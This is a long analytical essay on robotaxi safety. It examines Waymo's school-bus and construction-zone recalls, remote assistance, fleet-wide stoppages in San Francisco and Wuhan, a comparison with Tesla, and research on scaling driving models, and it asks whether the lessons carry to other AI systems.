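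Koopman thinks Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operating domain until it could prove that a repair worked. It could have avoided bus routes at school times, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Route information is easy to get, because districts publish stops and times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding the routes would reduce service at busy hours, and waiting behind every parked school bus would hold up traffic.

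Waymo replied that no collisions had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that the cars' behaviour "should be better". In January, Waymo told an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

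The absence of collisions is weak evidence here. With about two dozen recorded passings in Austin and no collision, the true risk could still be as high as 12% per passing. The pedestrian figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and stopped school buses are a tiny part of that. It is a good reason to think the cars protect pedestrians in general, but it doesn't show that they match a careful, competent human driver in each specific situation, as Koopman demands.

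### A fair comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. An officer with the Austin school district's police said the department had issued more than 7,000 violations, only 24 of them to Waymo, but that about 98% of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive another.

Koopman compares violations per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per hundred cars, against roughly one per hundred for other vehicles. But Waymo's cars covered about 15 million miles in Austin in the nine months to June 2026. With a fleet of 200 to 400, each car would have driven about four to seven times as far as the average American driver. Adjusting for distance reduces Koopman's twelvefold gap to about two- or threefold.

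The 98% figure also doesn't show that tickets teach people to stop. If about 1% of drivers are caught in a semester, nearly all of those ticketed once would avoid a second ticket by chance, even if they learned nothing. Waymo's cars, however, share their software, so they are more like one driver who was caught 24 times.

Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a fairer measure than violations per car or per mile. School bus cameras could supply it if someone counted the vehicles that waited as well as those that passed, at the same stops and times. It would also help to separate passings with a child in the road from those after everyone had boarded. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, which would supply the figure needed to calculate Waymo's rate. Waymo's safety board looked at rates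 of improper passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give those rates.

### Freeway construction zones

The freeway failure came back after more than one attempt to prevent it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
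| 18 May | Seven Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles | New software from 16 June; return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide |
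| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles | No permanent remedy for closed lanes by 30 November |

In the amended June filing with NHTSA, Waymo said the Bay Area incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger, recalled that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

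The June remedy addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also tried to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote assistance more ways to help.

The June repair may have worked at first, despite the eight incidents in October and early November. If the filing that Rivers describes lists every closed-lane incident since June, the cars drove on freeways for 14 weeks without one. At the autumn rate, they would have had about 21 in that time. Something may have changed in the autumn, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or the number of closures. Alternatively, Waymo may simply have begun its list in October.

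*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the 6 November update was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered the Burlingame closure. California's DMV then called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering zones with workers in them despite the corrections after 18 May. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. A car's attempt to get past a Highway Patrol rolling roadblock that same week also contributed to the ban.

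One of Waymo's November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers traffic that police direct by hand, and Waymo had deployed a fix for that problem before filing. Both recalls include the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so the newer generation evidently still had both weaknesses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into "more complex driving environments".

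Only keeping the cars off freeways reliably prevents these incidents, a response similar to what Koopman wanted for school buses. But as with Waymo's flood restrictions, a lack of incidents while the cars are kept away is not evidence that the software has improved.

### Why construction zones are hard to repair

Road crews rearrange cones, barrels, signs and lanes to suit each job, so construction zones vary widely. A car that now responds correctly to a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix may still respond incorrectly to a line of cones in California.

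Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) measured how well driving software handles this variety in *Dash2Sim*. They reconstructed 4,244 construction-zone scenes in 17 American cities from dashcam videos, then used 2,201 of them to test planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The simulator gave each planner the exact position of every object, so no planner could fail because it hadn't detected a cone. They included a scene in the tests only if the human driver's recorded path scored above 90 out of 100.

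Three planners trained on a million samples of other driving scored between 18 and 33. One that followed hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with a rule-based safety check scored 58. All five often failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layouts required. Ghosh and colleagues identify unfamiliar layouts as the main difficulty for the learned planners.

Part of the problem was that the planners tended to follow the centre of a mapped lane, which works well on an ordinary road but not where cones lead traffic across the markings. When the simulator stopped penalising planners for using lanes that the human driver had avoided, the best score rose from 58 to 69. These were research planners, not Waymo's, so the scores don't measure how its cars perform, but they suggest that better cone detection alone would not be enough.

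### How imperfect repairs change the model

Suppose that each repair works with probability q, and that a failed repair leaves the failure as common as before. The expected remaining rate becomes

R(m) = Σ rᵢ exp(−q rᵢ m)

This is the rate that perfect repairs would give after qm miles. If half of all repairs work, a company needs twice the mileage to reach any given failure rate. That slows progress but does not stop it, and it matters much less than how heavy the tail of rare failures is.

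Updates that introduce new failures are a bigger problem, as the school-bus error illustrates. Suppose that updates add new kinds of failure at a steady λ per mile, and that every kind eventually shows itself. Each one then causes 1/q failures on average before a repair works, so the long-run failure rate cannot fall below

λ / q

If updates add one new kind of failure per 50 million miles and half of all repairs work, the fleet will have at least one failure per 25 million miles, however far it has driven. A larger fleet can lower this minimum rate because a company can spread the same number of releases over more miles. Better testing before release would also lower it.

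Real repairs also take time. Eight weeks passed between the first school-bus incident that Waymo attributes to the error and the end of the repair's rollout, and the fleet drove about 25 million miles in that time.

### When a fix causes another error or passes the wrong test

Both of Waymo's failures involved a conflict between two sensible aims. The car should get out of a bus's way but also wait for children, and on a freeway it should avoid hazards but also stay out of closed lanes. Waymo's repairs changed which aim takes priority, and any such change can cause the opposite mistake. A car that gives more weight to cones might be slower to cross a line of them when a truck has stopped ahead. There are no reports that the June update caused this, but engineers have to test for it as well as for the original failure.

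Tests can also miss what cars encounter on the street. Waymo reported in its filing that validation of the school-bus fix was successful, but the violations continued. It later worked with the Austin school district to collect data on buses' light patterns in various conditions, which suggests its earlier data had gaps. Ghosh and colleagues note that driving simulators typically use recordings from only a few cities. Testing the software alone would not have caught the wrong answer from the remote assistance agent in Michigan.

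Koopman suspects that Waymo's software may have moved towards end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. Koopman expects such systems to handle ordinary driving better but to be harder to correct in unusual cases, because engineers cannot simply edit a rule. The claim about Waymo's software is speculation, and the error described in the company's filing sounds more like a conflict between separate parts of the software.

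The rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to confirm on the road that a repair worked. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two weeks without one would have been enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 20 weeks, or more than half a school year. The floodwater failure has only one known incident, so Waymo's cars would have to drive about 700 million miles without another to confirm that a repair had made any difference.

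## Which surprises do crash counts leave out?

Crash counts and recalls miss most of the moments when a driverless car can't work out what to do. The car may ask a person for help, or stop in the road until someone moves it. Companies keep most of their figures on these help requests and stops private, though the figures would show much sooner than crash counts whether surprises are dying out. Hundreds of cars in a large fleet can also stop at once for the same reason, a kind of failure that a single car can't have.

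### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people at a distance help their vehicles. Waymo's reply to Markey (2026) describes these steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent trained for that type of question. Agents don't watch particular cars.
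3. The car goes on making its own driving decisions, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent gives information or advice. This may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The car checks the advice against current conditions, and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path.
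6. The agent returns to the pool, typically within seconds.

The car does the steering and braking throughout. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Aurora doesn't allow remote driving of its driverless trucks, which are supposed to pull over safely if nobody answers.

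A slow answer therefore shouldn't cause a crash, but a wrong one can still be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites the Waymo that passed a school bus in January after an agent gave it a wrong answer. The companies had all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it can't easily reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together.

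### How often do cars ask for help?

Cruise is the only one of these companies to have published how often its cars get human assistance, and it did so under pressure. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise corrected this to one assistance session every four to five miles, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. All seven companies that Markey asked in 2026 refused to give a figure.

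| Company | How often cars ask | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Every 4 to 5 miles | Help during 2–4% of driverless time; over 98% of sessions answered within 3 seconds; one agent per 15–20 cars |
| Waymo, 2026 | Withheld; rate per mile "materially reduced" over time | About 70 agents on duty at any time; 3,000 cars |
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Zoox, 2026 | Withheld | None that would give a rate |

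Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other if most sessions were short. At an average of 15 mph, a car would start a session about every 18 minutes, and 2–4% of that time is roughly 20 to 45 seconds. Cruise's Kyle Vogt said that many sessions were quick confirmations and that the car often resolved the question before anyone looked.

Waymo's staffing gives a rough ceiling on how much help its cars receive. Its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, a much lower ratio than Cruise's, but many of those cars are parked or charging. If cars on the road average 15 mph, about 1,600 are driving at a time, or 23 per agent. Cars could then be getting help for at most about 4% of their driving time, the top of Cruise's range. The true share must be lower because agents are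 sometimes idle, but the staffing figures don't show that Waymo's cars need much less help than Cruise's did.

### Could these requests replace the disengagement?

Requests for help cover paid driverless service, which disengagement reports left out. They are also common enough to show a trend quickly. Even if Waymo's cars requested help only once per 1,000 miles, the fleet would send about 4,000 requests a week, enough to detect a 10% change from one week to the next. At Waymo's recent rate, injury crashes happen only two or three times a week, so a 10% change in them would take many years to confirm.

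Comparing requests per mile across cities could also help distinguish between the two hypotheses, by showing whether each new city starts with fewer than the last one did. Waymo told Markey that it already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it could probably make this comparison without collecting new data.

Waymo objects that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well its system performs, because most requests resolve themselves and cars may send them even when the system's confidence is high. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* likewise argues that frequent requests aren't about safety. Cruise's figures support this. Its cars sent requests about 20,000 times as often as its test drivers reported disengagements in 2022, so nearly all the requests must have concerned something milder than a disengagement.

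Companies can also change how often their cars request help without changing how well the cars drive. Vogt wrote that Cruise had little financial reason to reduce its requests much further, and that having people review some situations was useful. A company that wanted a lower rate could make its cars request help only when nearly stuck, much as test drivers can lower the disengagement rate by taking over less readily.

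A more serious problem is that overconfident software would send fewer requests and make more mistakes. A falling request rate is therefore good news only if mistakes made without a request, such as traffic violations and hard braking, are falling too.

These objections apply more to the raw total than to the underlying data. Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. Counting only those sessions would exclude the cleanliness checks and most of the confirmations. Their number per mile, broken down by city and reason for asking, would be the best missing evidence on whether surprises are becoming rarer. It would include situations that the car got through safely with help, where new kinds of failure might appear before they cause harm. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, which favours the optimistic hypothesis, but without numbers outsiders can't tell whether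 they fell in new cities as well as old ones.

### Cars that stop in the road

Outsiders can observe a stalled car more easily than a request for help. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by 16 August 2023. Some cars had stopped for no apparent reason and blocked a street for hours. Others had failed to give way to fire engines or buses. Chen and Shladover counted only 44 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars in the city, in a count that ran to the same month.

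The city's count depends on whether people report incidents and on how many robotaxis are driving. Incidents in which driverless cars obstructed the fire department later fell, but *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of that drop to the grounding of Cruise's fleet. In 2026, a CNN investigation again found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

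The quarterly reports that robotaxi companies send to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) should be a better source. At first they gave totals for collisions, citations, complaints and stops more than 18 inches from the kerb, but no details on stalled cars. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) added "stoppage events", stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, and required the time and place of each incident.

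The public still can't use the stoppage data to measure a trend, because Waymo claims it is confidential. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, compiled from the public files, gives 7.1 collisions and 13.0 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, but no rate for stoppages. The DMV's new quarterly reports also cover stuck cars, so they may eventually show the trend.

### The San Francisco power cut

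Waymo has released stoppage figures for one day, 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation that day cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Goytia (2025), in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars blocked streets and junctions. Waymo at first declined to tell regulators in public how many had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It gave figures three weeks later.

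The cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that a car would sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it could go, then wait for the answer. This works well when a few lights fail, but when hundreds of cars met dark lights on the same afternoon, the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

The timeline combines Waymo's account with the city's, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

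| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights. Its cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking other fire crews. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed normal levels, and cars wait at junctions. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
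| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building. A Waymo blocks one of their vehicles, and a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo at 5:53. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so someone had to retrieve a car at most about 64 times. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but there was roughly one stoppage for every four or five crossings. Some stoppages had other causes, such as congestion.

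The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, up from six the previous Saturday but equal to less than 3% of Waymo's stoppages. Staff were busy with 40% more emergency calls than usual, and most of the stops were probably too short for anyone to report. Waymo's account was also incomplete. The company knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

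Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account mostly supports that view, although the software's routine requests for help created the backlog. City dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services lasted more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold. Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each one separately.

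Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. San Francisco wants regulators to require broader measures, including emergency plans that companies test jointly with the city. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings says the episode shows that regulators need rules for remote assistance.

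### The stoppage in Wuhan

Three months later, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. The stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city.

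Some cars stopped on elevated expressways, where passengers could open the doors but hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the cars' emergency buttons failed, the customer hotlines were busy, and other vehicles rear-ended stalled ones. Police and Apollo Go staff evacuated passengers one car at a time and towed the cars away, finishing in the early hours of 1 April. Police reported no injuries.

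The cause is less clear than in San Francisco. Police blamed a "system failure" in their preliminary assessment, while Apollo Go's customer service told local media about network problems, according to EVMagz. Baidu gave no official explanation in the days that followed, so outsiders can't judge whether it has fixed the problem. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (2026), from the investor website Value The Markets, attributes the stoppage to a lost cloud connection and reports that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April.

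### How many kinds of fleet-wide failure are there?

Engineers call these events common-cause failures, because one cause disables many units that would otherwise fail separately. Robotaxis are prone to them because they share software, phone networks, support staff and often the same streets. In one small, early example, five Waymos stopped in San Francisco fog in 2023 and blocked traffic, according to Fortune (2023). In another, an overloaded phone network reportedly stranded a group of Cruise cars.

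*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes another cause. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some idled until their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo's fix from the winter, marking an area as blacked out, doesn't help a car with a flat battery.

Fog, phone network problems, dark traffic signals and flat batteries can all make many robotaxis stop at once, with nobody able to clear them quickly. San Francisco had a warning of this before the power cut. In June 2025, its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. Emergency plans for clearing stalled cars would help regardless of what stopped them.

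### Why a low average rate doesn't rule out a mass stoppage

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis drive around the clock, and each stalls for an hour at an average rate r of once per 1,000 hours. If a share s of each car's stalls comes from causes that stop the whole fleet, then fleet-wide stops happen rs times an hour on average, regardless of how many cars are in the fleet.

| Causes of stalls | Average per car | Cars stalled at a typical moment | All 1,000 stall together |
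|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | Once per 1,000 hours | About 1 | Practically never |
| 99% separate, 1% shared | Once per 1,000 hours | About 1 | Once in 11 years |
| All shared | Once per 1,000 hours | None | Every six weeks |

All three fleets have the same average. If cars stall independently, the chance of finding even 100 stalled at a given moment is less than 1 in 10^150. If 1% of stalls are shared, the whole fleet will stop about once a decade, so several years of records could look the same as the first fleet's.

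The power cut is similarly hard to see in the real averages. Robotaxi services drove about 8.4 million miles in California that December, according to Platform Aeronaut, so the 64 retrieved cars come to one per 130,000 miles. Waymo's complaints per trip in California were lower that quarter than in the one before.

More driving is also a slow way to learn about failures that share a cause. A thousand cars driving nonstop for a year provide 8.8 million hours of evidence about cars stalling independently, but only one year of evidence about citywide power cuts. A year without a fleet-wide stop would show, with 95% confidence, only that such stops happen less than about three times a year on average. Adding cars would not improve that estimate, and it would leave more cars blocking the road during a stop.

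Growth can also leave remote assistance with a smaller share of spare staff. Vogt said that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed to handle bursts of requests, and that he expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car. That is correct when requests are independent. If requests keep 100 agents busy on average, the company will rarely need more than 130, so 30% spare staff is enough. With 10,000 busy on average, it will rarely need more than 10,300, so 3% is enough. But a power cut makes many cars request help at once, and a company that has trimmed its spare staff to 3% will fall behind almost immediately. If all 829 Waymos had requested help together and agents could take 70 extra requests a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes, even if no car needed help again at the next dark traffic light.

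## Does greater capability explain the gains, and does the lesson carry beyond driving?

Better software has probably made Waymo's cars safer, but public data can't separate its effect from those of sensors, maps, caution, route restrictions and human help. If the cars improved mainly because their models became more capable, greater capability might make other AI systems safer too. If the improvement came mostly from those other factors, there is less reason to expect this of systems that lack them.

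### Waymo's successive systems

The best test would compare old and new Waymo software on the same streets. Outsiders can't run that test because Waymo doesn't publish its mileage by software release or hardware generation.

Newer vehicles and software have not always performed better. Waymo's disengagement rate nearly quadrupled in one year, a rise the company attributed to a new vehicle. The school-bus failure appeared with a software update, and the two latest generations of Waymo's system shared the weaknesses behind the November 2026 recalls.

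One of those recalls concerns an ability that Waymo had recently highlighted. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published in August, describes a model trained with Google's Gemini that interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The model is too slow to control the car, so it passes hints to a faster system. Three months later, Waymo recalled its cars for mishandling traffic directed by hand. If those cars already had the new model, it had not eliminated the problem, though it may have made it rarer.

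### Waymo compared with Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's robotaxis are a useful comparison because Tesla relies more heavily on the capability of its AI than Waymo does. Its cars use cameras without lidar or radar, and an end-to-end network turns the images directly into steering and braking. The two companies now drive similar distances in Austin. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor (an employee who rides along) in the week ending 18 October 2026, compared with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 in the spring. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, while Tesla's best week was 558,000.

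For almost a year, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, it then released descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Every crash happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that had stopped or was creeping forward | 7 |
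| The Tesla hit a fixed object or parked vehicle while driving itself | 6 |
| A remote driver steered the Tesla into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| A car reversed into the Tesla | 1 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 |

The six objects that Tesla's software hit include a metal chain and a wooden utility pole. Waymo had already recalled its software over collisions with both kinds of object, and its filings were public. This suggests companies may have to discover many of the same failures for themselves.

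Tesla's driverless cars seem to crash more often than Waymo's. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles to September 2026, or about 12 per million miles (95% range about 8 to 18). Waymo's rate for all reported crashes in Austin is probably 5 to 6 per million miles. But Waymo had about 14 per million in its first million or so driverless miles in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive, and at a time when companies had to report more minor crashes. Tesla's higher rate could therefore reflect less experience rather than a worse design.

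Mileage figures suggest that Tesla's robotaxis are getting safer, although Motorhead argues the opposite. In late July, Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). By Motorhead's count, the cars had already had six crashes in May and June. Combining the two sources gives very roughly 20 crashes per million miles up to the end of July and 10 in August and September, though the fall could be due to chance.

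Injury figures don't yet show whether Tesla's or Waymo's robotaxis are safer. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, says Tesla's first robotaxi safety report claims 3.1 million miles to 18 October without an injury, compared with about nine injury crashes expected from human drivers. If those figures are right, Tesla's cars are very probably safer than human drivers by this measure. But Waymo's cars would be expected to have only about two injury crashes over that distance, and would have about a one-in-eight chance of having none.

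Motorhead lists a driverless Tesla crash that sent someone to hospital. Tesla may have left test drives out of its report. Its newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says the two with injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a driver on board. Tesla's service closes from midnight to 6 a.m., so it avoids some of the hours when people crash most often.

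Austin should eventually provide a better comparison. If each company keeps driving about 420,000 miles a week there, a twofold difference in their rates of reported crashes would probably show within three months, and a twofold difference in injury crashes in about two years. But Tesla would have to keep reporting its driverless miles separately. On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles without saying whether they included supervised driving, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. To reach that total with driverless miles alone, it would have had to average more than a million a week since mid-October, about twice its earlier best.

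Other companies' records are even less complete. Zoox describes its crashes but doesn't publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate. Understanding AI found five Zoox crashes with reported injuries between August 2025 and March 2026, some with a safety driver on board. Baidu's Apollo Go had announced 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, more than any company except Waymo, but China publishes no crash data.

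Tesla's consumer driver-assistance software has covered far more miles, but human drivers prevent many of its mistakes. Senator Markey's office (2026) found "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures for the software. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records of fatal crashes were still redacted in November.

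### Do larger models make fewer mistakes?

Experiments on driving models can isolate the effect of capability better than crash records can, because researchers can change a model's size or training data while keeping everything else the same. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

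They measured error by cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what the road users actually did. With a computing budget C, the best achievable loss followed

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, L∞. The floor could mean that some traffic is impossible to predict. Baniodeh and colleagues think that limited data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene are more likely reasons for it.

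The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is computing power. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide computing power between model size and training examples, but they don't measure how quickly errors fall.

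Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive in 30-second simulations, and the number of failures also fell as the training budget grew. But they counted a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver, so the count mixes crashes with harmless differences in pace. They also caution that their range of training budgets was too narrow to establish a power law for failures.

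Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer surprises on the road, because ordinary driving dominates the average. At the average speed in Waymo's data, a dangerous situation that lasts ten seconds and occurs once per million miles takes up about one second in every 29 million. Even if the model's error in that situation were 100 times its average, the overall loss would rise by less than 0.001%. Rarer situations may not be in the data at all. The dataset covers 5.6 million miles, so a situation that arises once per 100 million miles has about a 5% chance of appearing in it.

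However, a car can learn from other people's driving as well as its own. In the same research, ten miles of watching other road users helped as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A car passes many other vehicles, so a fleet may collect more examples of odd manoeuvres than its own mileage suggests.

Other studies disagree about how much more data helps:

- Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reduced its average path error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres with five times as much data, but only to 0.874 metres with 20 times as much. The number of training steps stayed the same, which may have limited the benefit.
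- *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that planners trained to produce a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. Diffusion planners, which can represent many possible paths, kept improving steadily.
- Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026).

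The last result is what we would expect if much of the remaining difficulty comes from rare situations. It also means that a larger model is not enough on its own, and that a company needs some way to find or invent those situations.

### Sensors, maps, caution and limits

Waymo doesn't credit its models alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this standard favours Waymo, which has a long head start over its rivals. Waymo's claim is plausible, but the company hasn't published the tests that would let outsiders check it.

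Several things besides a more capable model could lower the crash rate:

- **Sensors.** Thirumalai said that Waymo's models could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Better sensors can prevent a crash without any improvement in the car's judgement.
- **Maps.** Detailed maps let the computer concentrate on what has changed, such as a detour. They can also mislead it, as the wrong lane edge on Cruise's map did in 2023.
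- **A separate safety check.** A second system examines each path that Waymo's main software proposes and can block it. This resembles Koopman's "checker", although Waymo's version also uses AI.
- **Caution.** Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars contributed to serious crashes, their mistake was almost always excessive caution. The same tendency probably prevents other crashes.
- **A limited operating domain.** Leaving the freeways in November 2026 ended Waymo's closed-lane incidents there without making its cars any better at driving.
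- **Remote help.** Advice from a person may prevent mistakes that would otherwise count against the software. Remote driving can also cause them. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes with a remote driver in control, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Some of these factors help explain why Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but they are weaker explanations for why the cars have improved. Waymo has had lidar, radar and detailed maps throughout its driverless service, so having them can't explain a recent fall in its crash rate. Cruise had them too, along with remote assistance and a limited service area, and one of its cars still dragged a pedestrian.

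Crashes of the types that depend more on Waymo's own driving have halved since September 2025, which is therefore some evidence of better software. But better software can mean safer rules and more cautious settings as well as more capable models. Waymo could largely settle how much the models contributed by running old and new ones through the same recorded situations, with the same sensors, maps and safety check, and publishing the results.

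### The case for applying the record to other AI

Whatever the cause, Waymo's driving system is an example of an AI becoming much safer than people in an open world, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It achieved this without a complete list of what could go wrong, and its injury rate didn't rise as Waymo more than doubled its mileage and entered new cities.

New kinds of failure kept appearing, but they did little harm. None of Waymo's eight recalls since 2024 involved a reported injury. This is evidence that a system can be safe enough to use before every rare failure has been found and fixed. A general ability to avoid people and obstacles can prevent harm in many situations that engineers never considered.

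Some of that protection comes from the task of driving. Slowing down is usually a sensible response to an unclear situation on the road, and most crashes hurt only a few people. An AI system that manages a power grid or a large investment may have no equally safe default, since doing nothing can cause a disaster.

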